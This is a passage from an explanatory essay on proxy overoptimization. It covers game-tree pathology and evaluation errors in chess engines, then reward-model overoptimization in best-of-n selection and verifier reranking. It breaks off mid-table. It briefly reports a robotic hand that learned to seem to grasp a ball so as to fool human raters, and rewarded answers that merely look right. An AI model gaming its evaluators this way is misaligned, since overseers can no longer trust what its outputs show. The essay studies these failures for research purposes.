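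Berliner also took the lack of progress between 1968 and 1973 as a sign that the usual method was close to its limits, but programs kept improving by searching deeper. Kaindl's *Minimaxing Theory and Practice* cites a later paper in which Berliner found that the horizon effect seldom changes the move played once the search is deep enough.

#### Material greed

The opposite error is to take a small gain now and lose a larger one later. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn two steps from promotion. A three-ply search finds that pushing the pawn forces Black to give up a knight for it. This exchange increases White's lead in material, so the program plays it, and then has to deliver checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously difficult. White could instead have made two preparatory bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, and then promoted the pawn to a queen.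 The program does not find this plan because the promotion is more than three plies away.

Berliner blamed evaluation functions that "insist on maximizing" whatever they detect within the search horizon. He proposed treating the pawn like money in the bank, to be spent only after the program had compared the ways of spending it. Kaindl notes that material was still by far the largest term in the score in programs of the 1980s. Weighting material heavily also has advantages, since it is a fairly reliable guide in quiet positions.

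### Blocked positions and fortresses

Some errors remain at any practical search depth. In a *fortress*, one side has much less material but the other cannot break through. The position is a draw, but a program that mainly counts pieces scores it as a win.

Berliner's thesis gives a simple example of an ending with kings and pawns in which White is a pawn ahead and wins by walking the king round by way of a3. If White had another pawn on b4 and Black had another on b5, White would still be a pawn ahead, but the game would be a draw because the black pawn would guard a4, the only square from which the king could go further. Berliner expected the programs of the time to miss the plan even in the winning version. He thought they would move the king to the most central square, because the evaluation function rewards central kings, and then shuffle it back and forth.

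An extreme example is the position named after the mathematician Roger Penrose, which his institute publicized in 2017. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against four white pawns. But Black's own pawns trap the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. An engine that searches ten plies deeper still favors Black, because Black is far ahead in material at the end of every line it searches. The game isn't drawn until each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

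### What neural evaluation changed

Up to version 11, the open-source engine Stockfish used a hand-written evaluation function with terms for features such as piece placement, piece activity and the phase of the game. According to *Chess AI* (2021), version 12 replaced it with a small neural network trained to predict the score that the old function would give after a search of moderate depth. The network is about half as fast as the old function, but its greater accuracy makes up for the lost speed.

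Training of this kind builds part of the search into the score. It should help with errors that a somewhat deeper search corrects, such as overlooking that a bishop is about to be trapped, but much less with fortresses, because the deeper search that supplies the training target makes the same mistake.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained from scratch, takes its training target from game results instead. It plays against itself, and training reduces the squared difference between the score its network gives a position and the result of the game. A blocked position then gets a score close to a draw if AlphaZero has often reached similar positions and failed to win them. If AlphaZero rarely reaches such positions, the network has to extrapolate, and extremal Goodhart applies.

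Such changes, together with better search, have made engines much stronger. *PAWN* (2026) rates the newest version, Stockfish 18, at 3692 and the original at an estimated 2747. With that gap, the original would be expected to win fewer than one in a hundred games against Stockfish 18.

#### Errors that remain

Strong engines still misjudge some positions that people understand. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected five sets of chess puzzles that are hard for computers, including Penrose's positions, and noted that humans can solve most of them. They attribute the failures partly to AlphaZero's training, which settles on one way of playing that is very good in the positions encountered in training but may generalize badly to others.

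Their remedy was a team of players that share one network. Every player earned a reward for winning, and all but one earned an extra reward for placing pieces differently from the most similar other player. The team solved more puzzles than the ordinary AlphaZero and succeeded even on Penrose positions. In normal games, choosing the best team member for each opening was worth about 50 rating points. One of the team's measures counts a puzzle as solved if any player finds the solution. Zahavy and colleagues point out that nobody can select this way in practice, since it requires knowing the answer, so they also tested ways of choosing among the players without it. (Attacks on Go programs by trained adversaries are a separate matter, since they involve an opponent built to deceive.)

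Evaluation functions misjudge ordinary positions too. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, compared the scores that Stockfish 13 gives without searching with the results of its 20-ply searches, on two sets of about 100,000 positions. The scores of winning and losing positions overlapped considerably, most of all in positions that arose from strong play. This comparison understates the problem because it counts an error only if 20 plies of search correct it, so a fortress that Stockfish misjudges at both depths would be counted as correct.

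### Why deeper search might choose worse moves

In 1980, Donald Beal built a mathematical model to test whether scores that minimax search works back from the leaves are more trustworthy than scores assigned directly to a position. In the model, the minimax scores were slightly less trustworthy. Dana Nau independently found a large class of games in which deeper search leads to worse decisions. Researchers call this *game-tree pathology*.

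The models behind these results treat every position as either won or lost. The evaluation function mistakes one for the other with some probability e, and its errors on different positions are independent. Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, derive what one ply of search does to the error when the player to move has two moves:

| The two moves | The search misjudges the position if | Probability | With e = 10% |
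|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | it scores both as losing | e² | 1% |
| One wins | it scores the winning move as losing and the other correctly | e(1 − e) | 9% |
| Both lose | it scores at least one as winning | 1 − (1 − e)² | 19% |

Search increases the evaluation error only in positions where every move loses. It takes the highest score among the moves, so one mistake in the player's favour makes a lost position look won. This is best-of-n with no good candidates. Having more moves makes this error more likely. If a lost position has 35 moves and each has an independent 10% chance of looking like a win, the position will look won 97.5% of the time.

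Whether the error keeps growing depends on how many winning replies the opponent has one ply further down. If each of the two moves in the lost position allows two winning replies, the search misjudges each resulting position 1% of the time, as the first row of the table shows. Its error for the lost position is then 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, well below the 10% error of a direct score. If only one of the two replies to each move wins, the error is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%. Minimax search is therefore good at rejecting blunders that the opponent can punish in several ways, but bad at rejecting those with only one refutation.

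Wilson and colleagues argue that every interesting game has places where searching deeper does harm, because every such game has lost positions. Without them, one player would always win. They propose a search that estimates the error in each score and uses the score from evaluating a position directly, without search, where that is more reliable. In an artificial game with a 10% error rate, theirs was the only one of three methods that did not get worse with depth. However, it has to assume that errors are independent and that their rate is known. It also cannot use alpha-beta pruning, which lets ordinary programs skip lines that cannot affect the choice of move, so it searches less deeply in the same time.

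#### Two games on the same board

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) gives the clearest demonstration, using a game invented by Judea Pearl. Each square of the board contains a random one or zero. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square is left. If that square contains a one, the player who moved last wins. The natural evaluation function counts the ones left on the board.

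Nau then changed only the way the board is filled. In the new version, called the incremental game, every move in the game tree carries +1 or −1 at random, and a final square contains a one if the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore have similar values. With fourteen moves left to play, and one of the two available moves winning, the searches chose correctly this often:

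| Search depth in plies | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 9 | 55.6% | 96.6% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

In Pearl's game, a 12-ply search with fourteen moves left to play is about as good as tossing a coin. The search applies the evaluation function to positions with two moves left. When the program compares two such positions directly, the function picks the right one 95% of the time, but minimax search turns these good scores into a nearly random choice. A 13-ply search gets close enough to the end of the game to choose perfectly.

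Searching deeper can lead to worse moves in some positions of real games, an effect called game-tree pathology. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) reviews evidence from *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010). The earlier paper found the pathology in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in the chess endgames it examined, although deeper search helped overall. The African board game kalah was the first real game found to be pathological throughout, provided that players have enough moves to choose from.

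### A perfect score with known errors added

Nobody knows the true value of most chess positions, so nobody can measure the error of the score. But the ending of king and rook against king is small enough to solve completely. In *Search Versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko started from a database that gives the exact number of moves to checkmate for all 28,056 positions (counting mirror images once). They added normally distributed noise with mean zero to each number, at ten levels with standard deviations from 0.25 to 20 moves. They then ran minimax searches of up to 32 plies on the noisy numbers.

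Searching deeper reduced the typical error only slightly at best, and at some noise levels increased it. It also made all the scores too optimistic for White, even though the noise favoured neither side, and most of this bias appeared in the first two plies. This is another example of the optimizer's curse. White makes the last choice before the leaves and picks the lowest number of moves to mate, which tends to be one that noise has made too low. Black chooses one ply earlier and picks the highest number, but the numbers available are already too low, so this does not remove the bias.

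Yet the moves got better with deeper search when Sadikov and colleagues had White play out 25,233 positions against a perfect defender. With the least noise, White played practically perfectly without any search. When the noise was larger but its standard deviation was below three moves, White won in fewer moves as the search deepened, up to a depth that depended on the noise. Searching beyond that depth made little difference. With the largest errors, White could not force mate within the fifty moves that the rules allow.

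Deeper search can give less accurate scores but better moves because the bias is roughly the same for every move in a position and cancels when the program compares moves, as shared errors do in best-of-n. After Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the bias, the remaining error fell sharply with depth at the lower noise levels. Deeper search would have looked useless if judged only by the accuracy of its scores. With a poor evaluation function, however, play stopped improving with depth well short of perfection.

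### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero uses a different method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds its tree one position at a time. At each step it follows the moves with the best average score so far, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried, and then adds the new position's score to the averages along the path. One overvalued leaf distorts an average less than it distorts a maximum, but this does not guarantee that the method avoids pathology.

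Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that more search can lead to worse choices, at least in artificial games. In their games, a player in a won position always has one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with a probability they call the *critical rate*. They drew the positions' scores from the actual distributions of Stockfish's scores for winning and losing positions. They ran searches of 10 to 100,000 steps on 500 games per setting. When the critical rate was 1, so that only one move ever kept the win, more search eventually led to worse choices at every setting they tried. At 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and the search explored widely. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

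Errors in the score are only part of the cause. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that with a critical rate of 1 and a large enough bonus for rarely tried moves, the search gets worse even if every score is perfect. It spreads its steps so evenly that its averages include blunders no sensible player would make, and the averages for good and bad moves converge. Ordinary minimax search also got worse with depth in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

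Nguyen and Ramanujan also estimated critical rates in chess, and in 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled the rate was above 0.9. That would put a large part of chess in the dangerous range, but the figure is probably too high. The estimate ignores draws and depends only on whether Stockfish's score is above or below zero, so in a level position, a harmless move that takes the score from +0.1 to −0.1 counts as throwing away a win. They leave open whether Monte Carlo tree search ever gets worse with more search in a real game.

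### Why chess mostly escapes

In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson played versions of the chess program Belle against one another. They used the same evaluation function but searched to different depths, from three to eight plies. Each extra ply added about 250 Elo points, enough for an expected score of roughly 81% in a match. The eight-ply version beat the seven-ply version 16½ to 3½. Matches between versions with the same evaluation function, and therefore the same errors, could exaggerate the gain, but Kaindl found it consistent with results from tournaments between different programs. AlphaZero also depends heavily on search. It plays about 1,000 Elo points worse when it makes its network's first choice of move without searching.

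Nau's explanation is that neighbouring positions in chess have similar values. A side that is a rook ahead usually stays ahead whatever it plays next, as in the incremental game. Pearl doubted that this was enough, because one stupid move can spoil almost any chess position. Kaindl replied that a program tries every move, so most of its lines already contain a stupid move and lead to positions so one-sided that another mistake wouldn't matter. This seems right but incomplete. In the incremental game, twelve plies of search add only about ten percentage points to the share of correct choices, and Kaindl himself considered the improvement too modest to account for the effect of depth in chess. Neighbouring positions in the rook endgame also have similar values, yet its scores did not become more accurate.

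Pearl suggested instead that searching deeper helps because some lines of play end early. Chess is full of traps that end the game at once, and a program can score a finished game without error. Statistics from the program Merlin count against this explanation, because checkmates and stalemates usually made up less than 0.1% of the positions it searched. Searching deeper also helps when the search reaches no finished games at all.

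A broader version of Pearl's idea fits the evidence better. An evaluation function that counts pieces takes no account of a rook that is about to be captured, but a search two plies deeper reaches the position after the capture, where the count is correct. Deeper search thus replaces a guess about what will happen with a fact about material. Kaindl built a model on this idea, in which scores are much more reliable for quiet positions than for others, but could not analyse it mathematically, so it remains a conjecture. Luštrek gives a related, better-supported result in *Pathology in heuristic search*. He replaced wins and losses with a continuous scale and gave the scores normally distributed noise of the same size at every depth. The pathology disappeared, even without extra similarity between neighbours. Positions far down the tree are often clearly won or clearly lost, and noise of a given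 size rarely makes a won position score as lost, or the reverse. The pathology came back when only a few scores were possible.

It also matters that the opponent chooses the reply. Suppose an evaluation function misses one refutation in ten, independently of the others. A bad move with a single refutation then looks good 10% of the time, and a bad move with three refutations 0.1% of the time. Among 35 bad moves, the chance that at least one looks good is 97.5% in the first case and 3.4% in the second. The opponent's choice therefore eliminates many individual bad moves, but the rook endgame shows that the scores are still too high in general.

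This protection fails when the errors are shared. In a fortress, the defender may have a dozen replies that hold the draw, but if the evaluation function scores them all as lost, the search still rates the attack as winning. Shared errors do harm when they hide every refutation of one option, but not when they affect all of a program's own options equally. No experiment has separated these explanations in a full-strength engine. The evidence best supports a combination of two of them, similar neighbours and facts about material, because in Pearl's game deeper search still fails even though the scores grow much more accurate towards the end.

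A one-shot reranker lacks most of these advantages. It has no opponent to refute a candidate that scores too high. Drawing more candidates also leaves each one's score as uncertain as before, although a verifier that runs a program against tests does supply new facts. The reranker keeps only the benefit of similarity, because answers to the same question share some errors, which cancel when the answers are compared. Adding candidates is also more like adding moves to a single position than like searching deeper, and in Nau's models more moves make pathology more likely. Belle's gain of 250 points per ply is therefore poor evidence that a reranker will do better with 10,000 candidates than with 100.

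## Experiments in which a second reward model stands for the truth

Only experiments can settle whether a reranker does better with 10,000 candidates than with 100. These experiments are expensive because people have to judge the true value of the winners, and the differences are often so small that tracing a whole curve would take a very large number of judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the founding study of the subject, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a large reward model, which researchers call a *gold reward model*. Its score counts as the true value by definition, so a million judgements require only computing time.

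### How the experiment works

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early language model for following instructions. The experiment had five steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the higher scorer counted as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which Gao and colleagues kept for testing.
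3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these preferences. They are the proxies.
4. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote n answers to each prompt, and a proxy picked the one it scored highest.
5. The gold model scored the winner.

The proxies learn only which of two answers the gold model prefers, and they have fewer parameters than it does. Selection can exploit any errors they make in predicting the gold score.

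OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends best-of-n for such studies because it performs reliably and is easy to analyse. Even best-of-4 gave answers that people clearly preferred. One pool of N answers per prompt is also enough to estimate the result for every n up to N. If the answers are ranked by proxy score, lowest first, the answer at rank i is selected from every subset made up of itself and n − 1 of the i − 1 answers below it. These subsets are a share $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$ of all subsets of size n. Averaging the gold scores with these shares as weights estimates the expected gold score of best-of-n. The estimates are least certain near n = N, where they depend mostly on the top-ranked answer to each prompt.

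### A curve that rises and then falls

As n increased, the proxy score of the winners kept rising, while their average gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula describes the gold score R:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

R is zero for the base distribution and is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The square root is there because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For example, shifting a normal distribution by δ standard deviations gives a KL divergence of δ²/2 nats, so doubling the shift quadruples the divergence.

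The slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It is zero at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta},$$

where the true value reaches its maximum of α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Take invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2. The peak then lies at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives an n of about 1,400.

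| Candidates drawn | KL divergence in nats | d | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 10,000,000 | 15.1 | 3.89 | 0.86 |

The curve is flat around its peak. An operator who draws 60,000 candidates instead of 1,400 loses less than a tenth of a standard deviation and does about as well as with 80. The result becomes worse than with ten candidates only when the operator draws ten million. With these coefficients, the wasted computation would matter to an operator long before the lower quality did. If the proxy had a larger β, quality would fall faster past the peak.

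Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. However, the extrapolation was short in terms of d, which rises only from 2.4 to 3.2 when n increases sixtyfold.

All these divergences on the horizontal axis come from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. The formula gives too high a value when a model often repeats a short answer, so it is safest to treat the fitted curve as a law about the number of draws.

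#### What the two coefficients mean

In these experiments the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, though a straight line did not fit it well enough for prediction. If the score differed from true value only by independent, normally distributed noise, true value would also rise roughly in proportion to d, but less steeply, as the regression formula implies. Gao and colleagues therefore measure regressional Goodhart by how much the slope of the proxy score exceeds α. For example, when true values and errors both have variance 1, the winner's score rises by a little under 2 for each unit of d and its true value by a little under 1, so α is about 1 and β is zero.

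Noise of this kind cannot make the true value fall, so something else must explain β. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, because strong selection picks answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. They mention that other experiments in the same setting produced very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

This reading is plausible, but the fit does not test it. True value can also fall when errors merely vary more among bad answers than among good ones, as in the model of Yano and colleagues, and the shape of the curve does not show which cause is responsible. The formula also implies that true value eventually falls without limit, but the data stop at 10 nats and so cannot confirm this.

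### What moves the peak

With the amount of data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies reached a higher peak. Both α and β changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β declined. In the invented example, halving β doubles the maximum to 2.5 and moves it to d = 5, or 25 nats, where the original curve has fallen back to zero. Reaching that point with best-of-n would take about 200 billion draws. A moderately better reward model can therefore make overoptimization impractical to reach with best-of-n, even if its score remains imperfect.

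More comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. With 2,000, their test loss was 0.686, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, whereas training on 8,000 different ones lowered it to 0.655.

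The size of the model that writes the answers seemed to have little effect on how soon it exploited the proxy's weaknesses. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. This is weak evidence about larger models, because the experiment compared only two sizes, both small by current standards.

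*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports similar curves from open models, using proxies built on the Pythia language models and a different gold model. But in the best-of-n runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels because the decline was otherwise difficult to observe with the number of candidates they could generate. Overoptimization by best-of-n can therefore be too small to notice when the labels are clean and n is modest.

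Reinforcement learning against the same kind of proxy follows a different curve, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$. It uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to reach the peak and to decline from it, so the same number of nats doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in the two methods. When the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead, the two curves look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score and again saw a rise followed by a fall. Under looser limits on divergence,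 the best results often came within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. A parabola in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the logarithmic term.

### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and selection may use up to K nats of KL divergence, the gain in true value grows roughly like

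$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

Selecting harder helps until K reaches about log M, after which only more data can raise the limit.

The law comes from a deliberately simple model with a large stock of possible answers, whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p, independently of the other answers. Each comparison records which of two answers is better, and whoever chose the pairs did not know the true values or the future prompt. The gain Δ is the average true value of the selected answer minus μ.

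#### Why neither more data nor more selection is enough alone

The proof bounds the gain twice. For the KL budget, it uses a standard inequality that holds for any function f, any base distribution Q and any distribution P after selection:

$$E_P[f] \;\le\; D(P\,\|\,Q) + \log E_Q\!\left[e^{f}\right].$$

Let f be t(V − μ), where V is the true value and t is any positive number. The base distribution ignores true value, so V is normal under Q and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. This gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, leaves

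$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

No score can beat this limit, however accurate it is.

The bound for the data starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. True values are independent, so the comparisons carry no information about any other answer, and its expected value stays at μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt. The highest of m normal values averages no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, and so

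$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)},$$

where the 1 allows for picking an answer that nobody compared. Both limits apply at once, which is where the minimum comes from. Mislabelled comparisons do not loosen either of them, because noise only removes information.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a procedure can come close to these limits. Choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair once. This takes about M comparisons and, if the labels are exact, ranks all the chosen answers. Then draw about $e^K$ of those that suit the prompt and return the highest-ranked, which is best-of-n under another name. When K and the amount of data are both large, the gain is about

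$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\ \log(p\sqrt{M})\big)}.$$

Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of log M, this falls short of the upper limit by a factor of about √2 at most.

They advise letting the KL budget grow with log(pM). A smaller budget gives up gains that the data would support, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so this means raising n in proportion to the number of comparisons. The two bounds differ by only a factor of √2 in the gain, but that leaves open whether the useful number of draws grows like M or like √M. For a reward model with 300,000 comparisons, ignoring p, that is the difference between 300,000 draws and about 550. The paper also gives no estimate of p, so the advice covers how the budget should grow but doesn't cover where to start.

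#### Testing the bound

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs, then had each proxy select from n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n as high as 8,192. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across the values of n they tried.

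These peaks followed the predicted law closely. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation across ten amounts of data. A line in √M explained 80.3% and a line in M 57.1%, so the returns to data clearly diminish. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises by only 40%. The law also held when they sampled labels at random according to the difference in gold scores, which flipped about a third of them, and when they replaced best-of-n with a smoother reweighting of the same answers. Across the ten settings, the fit explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation.

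The evidence for the square root is much weaker. A line in log M explained 99.0% in the first case, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxy. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with exact labels. Over this range, however, the two functions are nearly linear in each other, and both lines have a free intercept, so the fits are hard to distinguish. The experiment also varied M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so 600 comparisons came from two prompts and 300,000 from a thousand. The curve may therefore partly reflect the benefit of more varied prompts.

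The theoretical model is further from real reward models than the fits suggest. In the model, a comparison gives no information about any answer outside the pair, yet almost all the test answers were texts on which no proxy had been trained. A real reward model is useful because it generalizes from the answers in its training data to others like them. The theoretical model represents this only through p, the overlap between prompts. The gold scores were also not normally distributed for the four prompts whose distributions the authors plotted, since the lower tails were longer than the upper ones. The law therefore seems to hold under broader conditions than the proof assumes, but the proof does not explain why.

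True value need not fall after the gain reaches its limit. In the theoretical model, it would level off without falling if the proxy were the best Bayesian estimate, because the expected true value of the selected answer would then equal its expected score, and extra selection cannot lower the expected score. A fall requires a proxy that is too confident about some answers. Aouad and colleagues do not say in their written analysis whether true value under the real proxies fell or levelled off after its peak. Their fits use only the highest point of each best-of-n curve, so they would be the same in either case. The evidence for a decline in best-of-n comes from Gao and colleagues and the replication with open models.

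The two laws are compatible. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the height of the peak is α/2 times the distance d at which it occurs. If α stayed constant as data increased, and the KL divergence at the peak grew with log M, the height would grow like √(log M), as Aouad and colleagues found. Nobody has tested whether α does stay constant.

### Errors that a gold model hides

One of the prompts in the OpenAI experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. By the experiment's standard, the pothole answer is the best of the three, although most people would say the only right answer is a sponge.

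A gold model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and the proxies learn from its labels. If it overrates confident or elaborate answers, the proxies learn to do the same. Selecting such answers then raises both scores, and a shared error counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Human judges add further errors, because they can reward what merely looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. For both reasons, the measured decline probably understates how far quality falls by the standard users care about. It could also overstate the fall, because strong selection favours answers unlike those the gold model learned from, and the gold model may wrongly score some of them low.

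A study of story writing shows how much can depend on the choice of gold model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models on the preferences of language-model judges, using a form of DPO rather than best-of-n. Their gold model, which had 32 billion parameters, was trained on votes on Reddit stories and matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. People wrote the stories in those pairs, however, so the figure does not show how well the gold model ranks stories by an optimized model.

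Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set, but the direct judges produced writers with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight settings. In one of those seven, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line. Raychev and colleagues had another, larger model compare the best stories from two of the settings. On the usual Elo scale, the gold ratings predict that the direct judges' writers would win about 68% of comparisons in one setting and 82% in the other. They won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40, respectively. Eighty comparisons are too few to establish which stories are better, but they give little support to the margins in the gold ratings. The larger model came from the same family as every other model in the study, and no human read the stories.

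The study also weakens a suggestion by Gao and colleagues, who found some evidence that proxies with equal test loss are equally robust to selection. Training with one of the reasoning judges produced a better writer when the judge was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. That result comes from training, not best-of-n, but it is a reason to doubt that a reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers shows how much selection it can withstand.

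None of these experiments tested prompts that differ in kind from those used to train the reward model. Gao and colleagues used only InstructGPT prompts, except in a setting where a model answers questions by browsing the web, which gave visually similar results. Aouad and colleagues took their 128 test prompts from the same collection as their training prompts. All were opening messages in English, and about a third were about coding. A reward model probably makes larger errors on unfamiliar prompts, even with few draws, so an operator could not rely on a peak measured at 1,400 draws on familiar ones. The curves are also averages over many prompts, and the gold score for a single prompt can jump up and down as n grows, as the riddle shows.

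## Experiments with answers that can be checked

Mathematics problems and programming tasks allow a firmer test, because their answers are right or wrong regardless of the score a reward model gives them. Researchers can compare a number with an answer key, or run a program on inputs whose correct outputs they know. They can then count how often a reranker picks a wrong answer, and how often it does so even though at least one of the n candidates is right.

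If a single candidate is right with probability p, at least one of n is right with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

which rises towards 1 for any p above zero. Researchers call the share of problems with at least one right candidate *coverage*. A reranker with a perfect verifier would reach it exactly, so any gap between coverage and actual accuracy comes from selection and not from the model that wrote the answers.

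The labels still contain some errors. A solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning matches the answer key, and a few keys are wrong.

### A trained verifier on school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment at OpenAI, described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each solution right or wrong using the answer key. They trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. On new problems, they used best-of-n, selecting the solution that the verifier scored highest.

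With 100 candidates per problem, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy kept improving up to 400 candidates and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a longer search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. They also found that a small verifier worked well on solutions from a much larger model, and thought this might be because verifiers rely on fairly coarse signs of correctness. Such signs could work on ordinary solutions but fail on the unusual ones that turn up among thousands of candidates.

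Accuracy improved further when the final answer was chosen by a vote among several high-scoring solutions. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200. With voting, a wrong answer that the verifier scores highly is chosen only if enough other high-scoring solutions share it.

### Right answers that the scorer misses

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate up to 10,000 candidates for each of 128 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 candidates to 98.44% (126 of the 128 problems) with 10,000.

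Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the final answer: the most common one, the one with the highest reward-model score, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement was from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more problem solved out of 128. With 10,000 candidates, nearly every problem had a correct answer among them, but the selection methods failed to pick it more than half the time. They put the start of the plateau at about 100 candidates in one place and at several hundred in another, but the difference matters little because the curves are so flat.

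Voting accuracy should plateau as n grows, because each answer's share of the votes settles at its probability under the base distribution, and after that the same answer keeps winning. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of plain and weighted voting converges to a fixed limit. In weighted voting, an answer's total depends on how often it occurs and on its average score, so one extreme score among thousands hardly matters. Best-of-n depends on the single highest score, so it has no such reason to settle early. When its average accuracy looks flat, gains on some problems may be cancelling losses on others.

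When the scorer missed a rare right answer, it was usually missing a real solution rather than a lucky guess. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions whose final answers were marked correct, and more than 90% of them used valid reasoning. Fifteen of the solutions came from problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time. Eleven of those fifteen were valid, one was not, and the other three matched the wrong answer key of a single problem. (The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched that key in 10,000 attempts.)

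This check covered one fairly capable model on the easier set of problems. Coverage on MATH also rose from 0.27% to 57% for Pythia-160M, a tiny model. Many of its right answers may well have been guesses. If so, coverage overstates what even an excellent judge of reasoning could achieve.

### Newer reward models on the same answers

Yano and colleagues used six reward models from near the top of a public ranking to score the answers that Brown and colleagues had published. The data cover 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 answers per pair. The problems come from MATH, GSM8K, a set of programming contests and a set of formal proofs. To estimate accuracy at a given n, they drew n of the 10,000 answers and repeated this 1,000 times.

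Their published shares imply the following split between the four phases of their theory:

| Higher mean score | Larger standard deviation | Predicted accuracy as n grows | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
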